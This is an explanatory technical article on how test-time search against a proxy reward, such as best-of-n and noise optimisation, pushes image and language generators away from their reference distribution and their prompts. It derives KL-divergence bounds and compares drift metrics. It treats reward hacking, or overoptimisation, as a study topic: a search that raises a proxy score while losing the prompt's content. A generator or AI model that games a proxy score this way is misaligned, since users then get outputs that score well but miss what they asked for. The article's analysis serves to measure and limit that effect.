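# How test-time search against a reward moves a generator's outputs away from the prompt

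## Generators, rewards and the two kinds of drift

Test-time search is a family of methods for getting higher-scoring outputs from a generative model without changing the model. The simplest method, best-of-n, draws n outputs for the same prompt, scores each with a second program and returns the one with the highest score. Other methods, for image models, adjust the random noise from which the image starts. More computation raises the score, but it also tends to move the returned outputs away from what the model would ordinarily produce.

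Search sometimes also moves a generator's outputs away from the prompt. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, the prompt "generate an image of a fly" and used an existing search method that adjusts the noise to raise an automatic rating of how attractive the picture is. The rating rose, but the resulting picture had no fly in it.

### The generator, the reward and the case for searching

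A generator is a fixed model that produces text or images from a prompt. Two runs on the same prompt give different outputs, so we can treat a generator as a probability distribution that gives each possible output x a probability p(x | c) for the prompt c. The distribution without search is the reference distribution. For the fly prompt, it presumably puts most of its weight on recognisable flies, some on bees and vague insects, and a little on pictures with no insect. Language models can be described the same way. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) describes best-of-n as drawing answers to a query independently from a reference distribution, then selecting one.

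The selection maximises a proxy reward, an imperfect score that stands in for what somebody wants. In the fly case, the score comes from the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of the open-data non-profit LAION, built on CLIP. The CLIP model converts images and texts into vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space where an image and a fitting caption are close together. The predictor is a small network that maps an image's CLIP embedding to a rating between 1 and 10.

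Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where those ratings came from. About 60% of the training images were photographs from an English-language photography competition site. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, and 18 volunteers rated the rest. The resulting predictor favours quite specific kinds of art. Over the 81,444 works in the WikiArt collection, cityscapes got a median score of 5.97 and abstract paintings 4.94. The predictor gave 6.5 or above to 208 of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, but to only one of 762 Picassos. These scores are for existing art, so they don't show how the predictor rates Stable Diffusion's flies, but they suggest which way a search will move the images.

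More importantly for the fly prompt, the predictor takes only the image as input, so an attractive image of a street at dusk can score higher than every candidate image of a fly. Other rewards also take the prompt. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) contrasts the aesthetic predictor with HPSv2, a reward model trained on human choices between two images for the same prompt. Having the prompt as an input helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the reward favors images that match it. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) cites an argument that image reward models give lower scores to deliberately ugly pictures even when the prompt explicitly asks for them.

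The true reward is the quality somebody wanted, here a good-looking picture of a fly. Nobody can compute it, so experimenters approximate it with a stronger "gold" reward model, a metric not used in the search, or human judges. Overoptimisation, also known as reward hacking, occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

Fine-tuning trains the generator's weights to score higher on the reward, while search leaves them frozen. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) uses this distinction to divide the field. Search is attractive mainly because it takes little time to start. Zhai and colleagues list 2, 12 and 24 hours of training for three fine-tuning methods, compared with 1.64 minutes per image for best-of-50 and 5 minutes per image for gradient adjustment of the noise. At 5 minutes each, search could make 24 images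 in 2 hours or 288 in 24 hours. On time alone, then, search suits a user who wants a few dozen images or often changes the reward, and fine-tuning suits a service that makes millions.

Search can also make up for a smaller generator. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a search with the small image model PixArt-Σ, using roughly a tenth of the computation that the larger FLUX.1-dev needs to generate one image without search. PixArt-Σ matched FLUX.1-dev on two automatic scores and beat it on two others. The search used three of these four scores to choose images, which biases the comparison towards PixArt-Σ, but PixArt-Σ also did better on the fourth, which came from a separate language-model grader.

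### How a diffusion model turns noise into an image

Most of the image generators in this literature are diffusion models. Their training starts by spoiling real images. Take an image X₀, shrink it by a factor a and add Gaussian noise, an independent bell-curve random number for every pixel, with spread σ:

X = a·X₀ + σ·Z

The noise makes the image slightly grainy when σ is small and hides it completely when σ is large. A network then learns to guess the clean image from the noisy one. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) proves that the guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have led to the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is given the noisy one. Knowing this average is equivalent to knowing the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable, which the literature calls the "score". This score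 is unrelated to a reward.

Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. The network predicts a clean image, and its first prediction is blurry because almost any image could lie beneath so much noise. The sampler moves the noisy image a small step towards the prediction, lowers the noise level and repeats. After tens or hundreds of steps, the image is sharp. The prompt is an extra input to the network that shifts every prediction towards images that match the text.

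A one-pixel example shows the role of the noise. Suppose the data contain only two equally common images, +1 (a fly) and −1 (a meadow), and set a = 1. The best guess from a noisy value x is then tanh(x/σ²). At σ = 10, a value of x = 3 gives a guess of 0.03, only slightly closer to the fly than to the meadow. Later, at σ = 0.5, a value of 0.6 gives 0.98, and the image is practically settled. If the sampler adds no further noise along the way, the starting noise determines the image, because every positive starting value ends as a fly and every negative one as a meadow.

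Real samplers come in two kinds, stochastic and deterministic. DDPM, the original sampler, adds a little fresh noise after each step, so the image depends on both the starting noise and the noise added later. DDIM, in its deterministic form, adds none, so the starting noise alone determines the image. In both cases, the output is fixed once all the noise is given. Ma and colleagues build their search on this fixed mapping. Some noises lead to better pictures than others, so a program can search for good ones by drawing fresh noises and comparing the results, trying small changes around a promising noise, or following the gradient of the reward back to the noise.

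### Units of computation

The natural unit of search effort for best-of-n is n, the number of complete outputs. For image models, the usual unit is the number of function evaluations (NFE), meaning forward passes through the network. For methods that follow a gradient, the unit is the gradient step, which involves generating an image, scoring it and backpropagating from the score to the noise.

Converting NFE into a number of candidates is simple but easy to get wrong. Ma and colleagues use 30 evaluations per FLUX image, so their search budget of 2,880 evaluations produces 96 candidates. Zhai and colleagues take 50 gradient steps with 100 sampling steps in each, or 5,000 sampling steps for one returned image. Generating fifty independent candidates with the same sampler would also take 5,000. Yet the gradient method takes about three times as long, 5 minutes against 1.64, presumably because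 of the backward passes, which NFE doesn't count. NFE doesn't count the scorer either. *Flash-BoN* (2026) criticises measuring search in NFE or arithmetic operations for this reason, and the omission matters more as scorers get larger.

Extra function evaluations can go into more denoising steps for one image or into more images, but only generating more images is search. Doubling the steps for a single image doubles the number of function evaluations (NFE) without selecting anything, so a curve of drift against NFE means little unless one knows how the evaluations were divided between steps and images.

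### KL divergence

To ask how far a search has moved from the reference distribution, one needs a distance between distributions. The usual choice is KL divergence. Write q for the distribution of outputs that the search returns and p for the reference distribution. Then

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) )

with the sum running over all outputs x. In words, it is the average of the log-ratio of the new probability to the old one, with the average taken over what the search returns. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

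The outputs for the fly prompt fall into two bins, pictures with a fly and pictures without. If the generator alone gives a fly 90% of the time and a search on the aesthetic score lowers this to 50%, the log-ratio is log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 for "fly" and log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for "no fly". The divergence weights each log-ratio by its bin's probability under the search, here one half, which gives 0.51 nats. If the search never returned a fly, only the "no fly" bin would contribute, and the divergence would be log(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats.

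The order of the two distributions matters: swapping them in the first case gives 0.37 nats instead of 0.51. The divergence is also infinite if the search returns anything to which the reference gives probability zero. Lu proves that sorting both distributions into the same bins can never increase the divergence, so 0.51 nats is a lower bound on the divergence between the distributions over whole images. That divergence would be larger if the search also changed the lighting, the background and the species.

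### Reference drift and prompt drift

Reference drift is how far the distribution of returned outputs lies from the reference distribution, and KL divergence is its standard measure. Prompt drift is loss of agreement between the returned output and what the prompt asked for. The two are easy to confuse because they happen together in the fly example. A few more two-bin cases show how they differ. The shares are invented, and the divergences are calculated from them using the formula.

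| Outputs that meet the prompt, without search | With search | KL divergence | Agreement with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.51 nats | worse |
| 90% | 0% | 2.30 nats | gone |
| 10% | 100% | 2.30 nats | much better |
| 99% | 95% | 0.04 nats | five times as many failures |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | poor, as before |

The 10% cases could be the correct outputs for a hard prompt, such as "exactly four flies on a blue plate", which the generator gets right one time in ten. A search that rewards agreement with the prompt and always succeeds moves 2.30 nats from the reference. The search that removed the fly entirely moved the same distance, but away from the prompt rather than towards it.

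Nearly the reverse happens when a generator is very reliable. Going from 1% failures to 5% is a divergence of only 0.04 nats, which most people would not call drift, though a user who makes thousands of pictures will notice. If the divergence is exactly zero, the search has not changed the distribution of outputs, so average agreement with the prompt cannot have fallen. Individual pictures can still miss the prompt, and for the four flies nine in ten will. Whether to call those misses drift is partly a matter of definition, since the distribution has not moved, but the user has the same complaint either way.

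Pinsker's inequality, which Lu reviews, implies that the share of outputs missing the prompt can rise by at most √(KL/2). A reference drift of 0.02 nats can therefore add at most ten percentage points of failures. At 2 nats the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits failures. Small reference drift thus limits prompt drift on average, but whether large reference drift comes with prompt drift depends on the reward.

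Ma and colleagues ran the same best-of-n search with FLUX on 200 prompts, once with the aesthetic predictor as the reward and once with CLIPScore, a measure of image-text agreement. Both runs had the same budget and therefore the same reference drift, because the divergence of best-of-n depends on n and not on the reward (ties aside). The average CLIPScore was 0.71 without search, 0.69 after searching on the aesthetic score and 0.82 after searching on CLIPScore. The rise to 0.82 is weak evidence of better agreement with the prompt, because a search will always raise its own target. But the score from ImageReward, a preference model that also weighs agreement with the text and was not used in that search, rose too, from 0.97 to 1.22, which suggests that the images did move towards the prompt.

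### What the measures capture and what they miss

KL divergence is the cleanest measure of reference drift where it can be computed. There is a formula for best-of-n, and estimates are feasible for language models because they assign an explicit probability to each text. Image models are harder to measure. Zhai and colleagues call the divergence between image distributions intractable and use an approximation instead. They also compare the images produced from the adjusted noise with those produced from the noise where the search began, which is a much narrower reference than everything the generator might produce for the prompt. A search that moved from one ordinary image of a fly to another would count as drift from the narrow reference, but not necessarily from the wide one.

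KL divergence doesn't measure how similar two outputs look, either. Lu gives the example of two distributions that each sit on a single point, a tiny distance apart, and have infinite KL divergence. A deterministic sampler with fixed noise produces such a single-point distribution, so the KL divergence between two nearly identical flies would be infinite.

Researchers on image models therefore often compare sets of images. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) passes both sets through Inception-v3, an image classifier, takes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the resulting feature vectors, and computes

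FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

FID compares only means and covariances, so images can score well without looking real. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, optimised 512 images of noise until their mean and covariance matched those of real photographs. The optimised images had an FID of 24.7, while a held-out set of real photographs had 58.6 (lower is better). An ordinary search would not find such images by accident, but a search that used FID as its target might.

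*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) proposed CMMD as an alternative to FID. CMMD compares the CLIP embeddings of two sets of images using a kernel, a function that is near 1 for two similar images and near 0 for dissimilar ones. The distance is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity across the two, all multiplied by 1,000 for readability. CMMD makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and needs fewer images than FID. In the paper's test, human raters preferred the full version of an image model to a deliberately truncated one in 92.5% of comparisons. Lower is better on both metrics, and CMMD also ranked the full model higher (0.721 against 0.951), while FID ranked the truncated model higher (18.42 against 21.40).

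When measuring drift, the choice of comparison set matters as much as the formula. Both distances usually compare generated images with real photographs, which tests realism. Measuring reference drift requires a comparison with the same generator's unsearched images for the same prompts. Zhai and colleagues use 900 such images, twenty for each of 45 animals. But they pool the images from all 45 prompts, which can hide images that don't match their own prompts. If a search returned a dog for every cat prompt and a cat for every dog prompt, the pool would look the same as before and CMMD would stay near zero, even though all of those images would be wrong.

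FID and CMMD also combine fidelity and diversity into one number, so, as *CADMA* (2026) points out, a change in that number doesn't show which of the two changed. This matters in practice for search, because selecting outputs with a fixed reward tends to make them resemble one another. If CMMD rises for fifty images of flies, the flies may look odd, or they may look good but all have the same pose.

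CLIPScore directly measures how well each image matches its prompt. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for judging image captions without human-written reference captions. It is the cosine of the angle between the CLIP embeddings of the image and the text, with negative values set to zero, times a constant. The constant varies, so scores can be compared only within a paper. The formula in *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) multiplies by 100, and Zhai and colleagues report values around 25 where Ma and colleagues report 0.7. CLIPScore is also coarse, and *FAGER* (2026) lists poor counting and weak handling of composition among the faults it inherits from CLIP. For example, it should detect a missing fly but may well not detect a fifth fly on the blue plate.

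Another check is to score the results with a reward model that the search did not use. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) searches on HPSv2 and also reports CLIPScore and VQAScore. One of the rival methods it tested scored clearly below the unsearched generator on both of these held-out scores, which the paper interprets as possible overoptimisation. However, held-out models are often related to the reward model. The aesthetic predictor is built on CLIP, CMMD uses CLIP embeddings, CLIPScore is computed with CLIP, and HPSv2 and PickScore, another preference model, were both developed from an open version of CLIP. An odd image that exploits a flaw in the embedding may therefore score well on both the reward and the check. Object detectors are more independent. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed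 Pruning* (2026) searches on ImageReward and checks the results with human raters and GenEval, a benchmark that runs object detectors on each image to see whether the requested things are there.

Human and model judgments come closest to the true reward, if they are interpreted in light of the question the judges were asked. Zhai and colleagues asked volunteers which image they would prefer to get, using their own trade-off between faithfulness to the prompt and looks. They told GPT-4o, the language model they used as a judge, to choose the image with the higher reward that still kept to the prompt, with a preference for soft light and against oversaturated colour. Both questions combine faithfulness with other qualities, so a win under either doesn't show how far the images drifted from the prompt. Ma and colleagues used a Gemini model that averages five ratings, one of them for accuracy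 to the prompt. It scored images from the aesthetic search higher than unsearched images, 86.04 to 84.29, though the searched images had a lower CLIPScore.

The set distances and KL divergence describe what a search procedure does over many runs, so they can't establish anything about a single returned picture. In the two-bin example, half the runs still end with a fly at a KL divergence of 0.51 nats, and one run in ten ends without one at zero. A picture from a best-of-n search also carries no mark of the search, because the generator produced it in the ordinary way and could have done so on the first try. Someone with one picture and one prompt has to use the measures that work image by image, or check directly whether the picture contains a fly.

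## Best-of-n selection: drift from the reference grows with the logarithm of n

If no two draws ever tie on the reward, the KL divergence of best-of-n's output distribution from the reference distribution is exactly log n − (n−1)/n, regardless of the generator or the reward. If ties can occur, this formula is an upper bound. Prompt drift has no such formula and can only be bounded, or modelled with extra assumptions about what the reward favours.

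### From ranks to a formula

The derivation replaces each output with its reward rank, the share of the generator's ordinary outputs for the same prompt that score no higher. A picture at rank 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the flies, bees and empty meadows the generator would produce for the fly prompt. Assuming for now that no outputs tie, the rank u of an ordinary output is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the reward measures, because a tenth of all outputs must lie in the top tenth, and likewise for any other fraction.

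Best-of-n draws n of these ranks and keeps the largest. The largest is below u only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of the largest rank at u is the derivative, n·u^(n−1). Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this density is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the generator's probability of an output of rank u. With n = 4, the top-ranked output becomes four times as likely, an output at the median half as likely, and an output at rank 0.1 1/250 as likely.

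KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over what the search returns:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log( n·u^(n−1) ) du = log n + (n−1) · E[log u]

where E[log u] is the average of log u over the selected ranks. For a uniform rank, −log u behaves like a random waiting time with an average of 1. The largest of n ranks corresponds to the shortest of n waiting times, which has an average of 1/n. So E[log u] = −1/n, and

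KL = log n − (n−1)/n

| n | KL divergence of best-of-n (nats) | log n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.16 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 |

Doubling n adds log 2 − 1/(2n) to the drift, which is always below 0.7 nats. Going from 64 draws to 1,000 takes almost sixteen times as much computation and adds only 2.73 nats, so best-of-n is a slow way to move far from the reference. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 draws. In OpenAI's experiments, reinforcement learning, which trains the generator on the reward, typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

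The table also lists log n, the natural first guess, because best-of-n resembles drawing from the top 1/n of outputs. A search that redrew until an output reached the top 1/n would have a divergence of exactly log n and would need n draws on average. Best-of-n drifts up to one nat less because its winner sometimes falls outside the top 1/n, which happens in 35% of runs when n = 10.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, compare best-of-n with redrawing by win rate, the chance that the returned output scores higher than an ordinary one. Without ties, best-of-n wins n/(n+1) of the time and redrawing wins 1 − 1/(2n). At ten draws that is 91% against 95%, so redrawing gets more reward from the same computation. But if the redrawing threshold is relaxed until its divergence matches best-of-n's 1.40 nats, redrawing wins only 88% of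 the time. Redrawing is therefore better when computation is the main constraint, and best-of-n is better when drift is.

### Repeated outputs make the formula an upper bound

The assumption of no ties fails when a language model returns the same text twice. OpenAI stated the formula on the condition that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single output has positive probability, but every text a language model can produce has positive probability. Several papers on language models still used the formula as an equality, until Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound and that the true divergence can be much smaller.

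Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one of which the reward prefers. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws are the worse one, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The divergence is therefore

KL = log 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ), with h(x) = −x·log x − (1−x)·log(1−x)

At n = 4 this gives 0.46 nats, compared with 0.64 from the formula. At n = 16 it gives 0.69, compared with 1.84. The formula's value keeps growing with n, but the true value can never exceed log 2, or 0.693, because a search that always returns the better output only doubles that output's probability.

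The general case works the same way. Each output occupies a stretch of the rank scale from a to b, whose width is the output's probability, and best-of-n returns that output with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. The formula treats every point in the stretch as a separate output and favours points near b over those near a. In fact, all the points in a stretch are the same output, so they have to be merged. Merging them groups both distributions into the same bins, which cannot increase the divergence between them.

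The formula overstates the drift by an amount that depends on how often outputs repeat. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, so the formula is nearly exact when n²δ is much smaller than 1. For 64 draws from a generator whose most likely output has a probability of one in a million, the error is at most 0.008 nats. The formula can also be very accurate when n²δ isn't small. For 64 draws from 1,000 equally likely outputs, the upper bound on the error is 8 nats, but a direct calculation gives an error of about 0.0002. Beirami and colleagues also computed the divergence for sets of 10 to 10,000 equally likely outputs. In each case the formula held while n was well below the number of outputs, and the true divergence levelled off once n reached roughly that number.

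With enough draws, the search almost always returns the single top-scoring output, and the divergence settles at log(1/p), where p is the generator's probability for that output. The divergence can level off before it reaches that value. In one of the paper's constructed examples, there are five outputs. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. Within a few dozen draws the divergence climbs to about log 4, or 1.39 nats, because the search has found the best of the four common outputs. It stays close to that value for the first few hundred draws, reaches about 1.8 nats at 1,000, and then climbs towards 9.21 as the rare output turns up more often. A flat stretch in a measured curve is therefore poor evidence that the drift has stopped.

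Where outputs do repeat, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only the generator's own probability p for the returned output:

d(p) = (1−p)ⁿ · [ log n + (n−1)·log(1−p) − (n−1)/n ] + [1 − (1−p)ⁿ] · log( [1 − (1−p)ⁿ] / p )

The last term treats the returned output as the top of the ranking, occupying the whole interval from 1−p to 1. The term before it treats everything lower as continuous, as the original formula does. Each run of the search gives one value, and the estimate is the average over several runs. For the two-output example at n = 4, it gives 0.50 nats, against a true value of 0.46. The estimate can never exceed the formula's value. The paper conjectures that, on average, the estimate also never falls below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical trials support this conjecture but don't prove it. The estimate is noisiest when a rare, high-scoring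 output appears in some runs and not in others.

The correction matters most for prompts with one obvious answer. The paper tested Gemma 2, an open language model with 9 billion parameters, on four prompts, using the model's own log-likelihood as the reward. For "What is the capital of France?" the formula was far too high at about 20 draws. Suppose the model gives one sentence about Paris 80% of the time and the reward ranks that sentence first. The divergence then cannot exceed log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, while the formula gives 2.05 at n = 20. A request for three tips on staying healthy should rarely produce the same text twice, so the formula should be much closer there. Because the researchers picked the four prompts by hand, the test shows that the error occurs in a real model but not how common it is. Even so, published curves of reward against drift that rely on the formula overstate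 how far best-of-n is from the reference.

### Images and other continuous outputs

The proof by Beirami and colleagues assumes finitely many outputs with distinct rewards, which doesn't suit an image generator fed with continuous noise. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) removes both assumptions. Its proof starts from the random waiting times, with the largest of n corresponding to the best output. The KL divergence between the largest of n waiting times and a single one is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. A fixed function turns waiting times into rewards, and a second step, possibly random, turns rewards back into outputs. Neither step can increase the divergence, so the formula remains an upper bound for images.

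The second step requires the search to return outputs with the same reward in the same relative proportions as the reference generator does. Breaking ties at random meets this requirement.

Mroueh also gives conditions under which the bound is exact. One is that no two outputs share a reward, which, taken literally, would exclude image rewards, since many pictures presumably have an aesthetic score of exactly 6. Balasundaram and Rameshwar require only that independent draws have different rewards with probability 1. A fine-grained score on continuous images meets that condition for practical purposes, so the numbers in the table are close to the true reference drift of an image search.

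A coarse score limits how far the divergence can grow. Suppose an object detector only passes or fails each picture, and half of the ordinary pictures pass. Selection then at most doubles a picture's probability, so the divergence stays below 0.69 nats for any n, as in the two-output example.

Drift grows with the logarithm of n when it is measured by KL divergence in the usual direction, which averages over the outputs the search returns. Mroueh's bound for the opposite direction, which averages over the generator's ordinary outputs, is n − 1 − log n. This is 59 nats at n = 64 and grows almost in proportion to n. The bound is this large because best-of-n hardly ever returns low-ranked outputs, which for the same reason get little weight in the usual direction.

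All these results apply to picking the highest-reward output once, from a set of finished outputs. Selecting blocks during generation adds drift at each selection. Softened versions pick an output at random, giving more weight to those with higher reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses one such version.

### The same drift for any reward

The derivation uses only the candidates' ranks, so the formula stays the same if the reward is doubled, squared (when it is positive) or replaced with a different one. The formula gives 3.57 nats for both FLUX searches by Ma and colleagues, which each chose among 96 candidates, although image-text agreement fell slightly in one and rose in the other.

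With an artificial reward, outputs can drift from the reference without drifting from the prompt at all. Suppose the reward is a hash of the pixels, a fixed but scrambled number unrelated to what the picture shows. Best-of-64 on this reward still drifts 3.17 nats from the reference, because it favours some exact pixel patterns over others. But the share of returned pictures with a fly in them stays at 90%, and the mix of lighting and species doesn't change either. Forecasting prompt drift therefore requires some information about how the reward ranks the outputs that fail the prompt.

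### How many violations selection can add

Even without that information, n limits the damage. The calculation here is an illustration from elementary probability, and its violation rates are invented. Call an output a violation if it fails to do what the prompt asked, and let ε be the share of violations among ordinary outputs. The search can return a violation only if at least one of its n draws is one. All n draws comply with probability (1−ε)ⁿ, so

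share of violations after selection ≤ 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ

With ε = 1% and n = 64, the limit is 47%. When nε is small, the limit is close to nε, so violations can become common once n is comparable to 1/ε. In the fly example, where 10% of ordinary pictures lack a fly, seven draws would be enough for half of the returned pictures to lack one.

The search reaches this limit only if the reward ranks every violation above every compliant output. If the ranking is reversed, the search returns a violation only when all n draws are violations, which has probability εⁿ. For the fly prompt with four draws, the share of pictures without a fly could therefore be anywhere from 0.01% to 34%. If the score is fine-grained, the drift from the reference is the same at both extremes.

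A bound that doesn't require knowing ε follows from choosing the worst ε for each n. The largest possible rise in the share of violations is then

n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1))

which is also Mroueh's bound on the total variation distance, the largest change in probability that the search can cause for any kind of output. It comes to 25 percentage points at n = 2, 78 at n = 16 and 92 at n = 64. Pinsker's inequality, applied to the KL formula, gives a weaker 31 points at n = 2 and 96 at n = 16, and nothing useful at n = 64.

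The same counting limits how much selection can help. If a share s of ordinary outputs satisfies a hard prompt, best-of-n satisfies it with probability at most 1 − (1−s)ⁿ, however good the reward. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared best-of-n from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with single images from a version of the model that others had fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. For prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, a person looking through eight images from the original model found a correct one for only 52% of prompts, so no reward could have raised best-of-8 above 52% on those images. A single image from the fine-tuned model was correct for 92%. Across all the prompts, the fine-tuned model also solved 20 that the original missed in 128 attempts, and the original solved only half of those when given 1,024 attempts.

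### A Gaussian model of prompt drift

The worst case assumes a reward that scores violations of the prompt above all other outputs. A milder assumption is that the reward has a slight negative correlation with how well an output follows the prompt. The following model is again an illustration, and its correlation is invented.

Measure the reward R and the agreement with the prompt A in standard deviations from their averages over ordinary outputs for one prompt. Assume that the two are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of −0.2, so that the reward accounts for only 4% of the variance in agreement. Agreement then splits into a part that follows the reward and an independent remainder Z:

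A = −0.2·R + √0.96 · Z

Selecting on R leaves the average of Z at zero. The winner's expected agreement is therefore −0.2 times its expected reward, which is the expected maximum of n standard normal numbers. This standard result on ordered Gaussian pairs is due to David and Galambos, and *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates it for any correlation.

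The expected maximum is 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000, so expected agreement falls by 0.31, 0.50 and 0.65 standard deviations, respectively. Each tenfold increase in computation reduces expected agreement by less than the one before.

For large n the expected maximum approaches √(2 log n), so prompt drift in this model grows like the square root of log n. The expression gives the right growth rate but estimates actual values poorly. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, advise against using it as an approximation unless n is enormous. It gives 2.80 at n = 50, where the true value is 2.25, and 4.29 at n = 10,000, where the true value is 3.85. The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists exact values up to n = 200. The expression is also an upper limit on the expected maximum, and Nobel (2023)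 points out in *Gaussian Extreme Values* that this limit holds even when the n numbers depend on one another. It would therefore cover a search whose candidates are variations on one another, provided each candidate's reward still had the same Gaussian distribution.

Because the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, the fall in agreement is roughly proportional to the square root of the drift from the reference. Mroueh proves a more general limit of this form. For any quantity whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a search with divergence KL can shift the average by at most σ·√(2·KL). At n = 100 the limit is 2.69 standard deviations. The reward rises by 2.51, close to the most any method could achieve at that distance from the reference. Agreement falls by only 0.50, because its correlation with the reward is weak.

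We can also use the Gaussian model to calculate a share of violations, which we can compare with the worst case. Suppose the 1% of ordinary outputs with the lowest agreement count as violations.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Fall in agreement, Gaussian model (standard deviations) | Violations, Gaussian model | Violations, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 1.6% | 3.9% |
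| 16 | 1.84 | 0.35 | 2.3% | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 3.0% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.65 | 4.4% | over 99.9% |

The two violation columns start from the same 1% and have the same reference drift at every n. They differ only in which outputs the reward ranks highest. A correlation summarises ordinary outputs, so it may be a poor guide to the best one in 64. A reward could correlate positively with agreement and still give its highest scores to a rare kind of glitch that ignores the prompt. At n = 4, the worst case produces about four violations per hundred pictures and the Gaussian model between one and two. A test on fifty prompts could easily miss that difference, though it would be obvious at n = 64.

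### Measuring prompt drift at many values of n

Where the top of the ranking is unknown, it is safer to measure prompt drift than to model it, and this doesn't require a separate search for every n. OpenAI describes a way to reuse one pool of N outputs. Rank the pool by proxy reward from worst to best and check each output against the prompt. Then average the results over every possible subset of n outputs, each represented by its winner. The output in position k wins in C(k−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so its weight in the average is

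C(k−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

With a pool of four and n = 2, the weights from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Weighting a pool of 1,000 checked pictures in this way gives an estimated violation rate for every n up to 1,000. The estimates become unreliable as n approaches 1,000, where the best picture gets all the weight.

Bhatnagar used this kind of averaging to compare several ways of picking the winner on 398 prompts, with 32 images for each. An idealised picker with access to correctness labels needed between seven and eight draws to match one image from the fine-tuned model. A practical picker, a vision-language model asked whether the image showed the prompt, did better than a single draw but worse than the fine-tuned model, even with 32 draws. This is direct evidence that n alone doesn't determine how well the returned images match the prompt, though it isn't an example of prompt drift,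 since both pickers moved the outputs towards the prompt.

Measured agreement with the prompt also depends on the judge used to check the selected images. At 16 draws, human judges scored the practical picker's images 5.5 percentage points below the fine-tuned model's. An automatic judge of the same kind as the picker showed no gap on the same images, because it accepted more of the picker's mistakes. A detector-based judge showed a gap almost twice as large as the one from human judges.

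A passing score is least reliable on prompts that need many draws. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the generator's answers are correct, about 5% of those that pass are wrong. If only one answer in twenty is correct, about 49% of those that pass are wrong. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in mathematical problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a passing and a failing answer, and had human experts re-examine answers that passed. The experts judged 28% of them wrong where two attempts were enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. The groups also differ in difficulty, so the rise doesn't isolate the effect of n on any one problem. Two language models that re-examined the answers judged only 24% and 13% wrong in the last group.

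## Soft selection and particle methods: drift that levels off

Hard best-of-n ties the strength of selection to the amount of computation, because each extra draw raises the reward an output needs to be selected. Soft selection separates the two by using a parameter β to set how strongly reward counts. The number of draws only determines how closely the search approximates the distribution that β defines. With β fixed, drift from the reference has an upper limit, no matter how much computation the search uses.

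### The tilted distribution

Suppose we want as much proxy reward r as possible, but we subtract 1/β units of reward for every nat of drift from the reference p. We are then looking for the distribution q that maximises

E_q[r(x)] − (1/β) · KL(q ‖ p)

The solution is the tilted distribution,

π_β(x) = p(x) · exp(β·r(x)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(β·r) over ordinary outputs and makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging the objective shows why. For any q it equals

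( log Z − KL(q ‖ π_β) ) / β

Z doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q is the tilted distribution, so every other q has a lower objective. No distribution with as much drift as the tilted one, or less, can have a higher average reward, because its objective would then be higher too.

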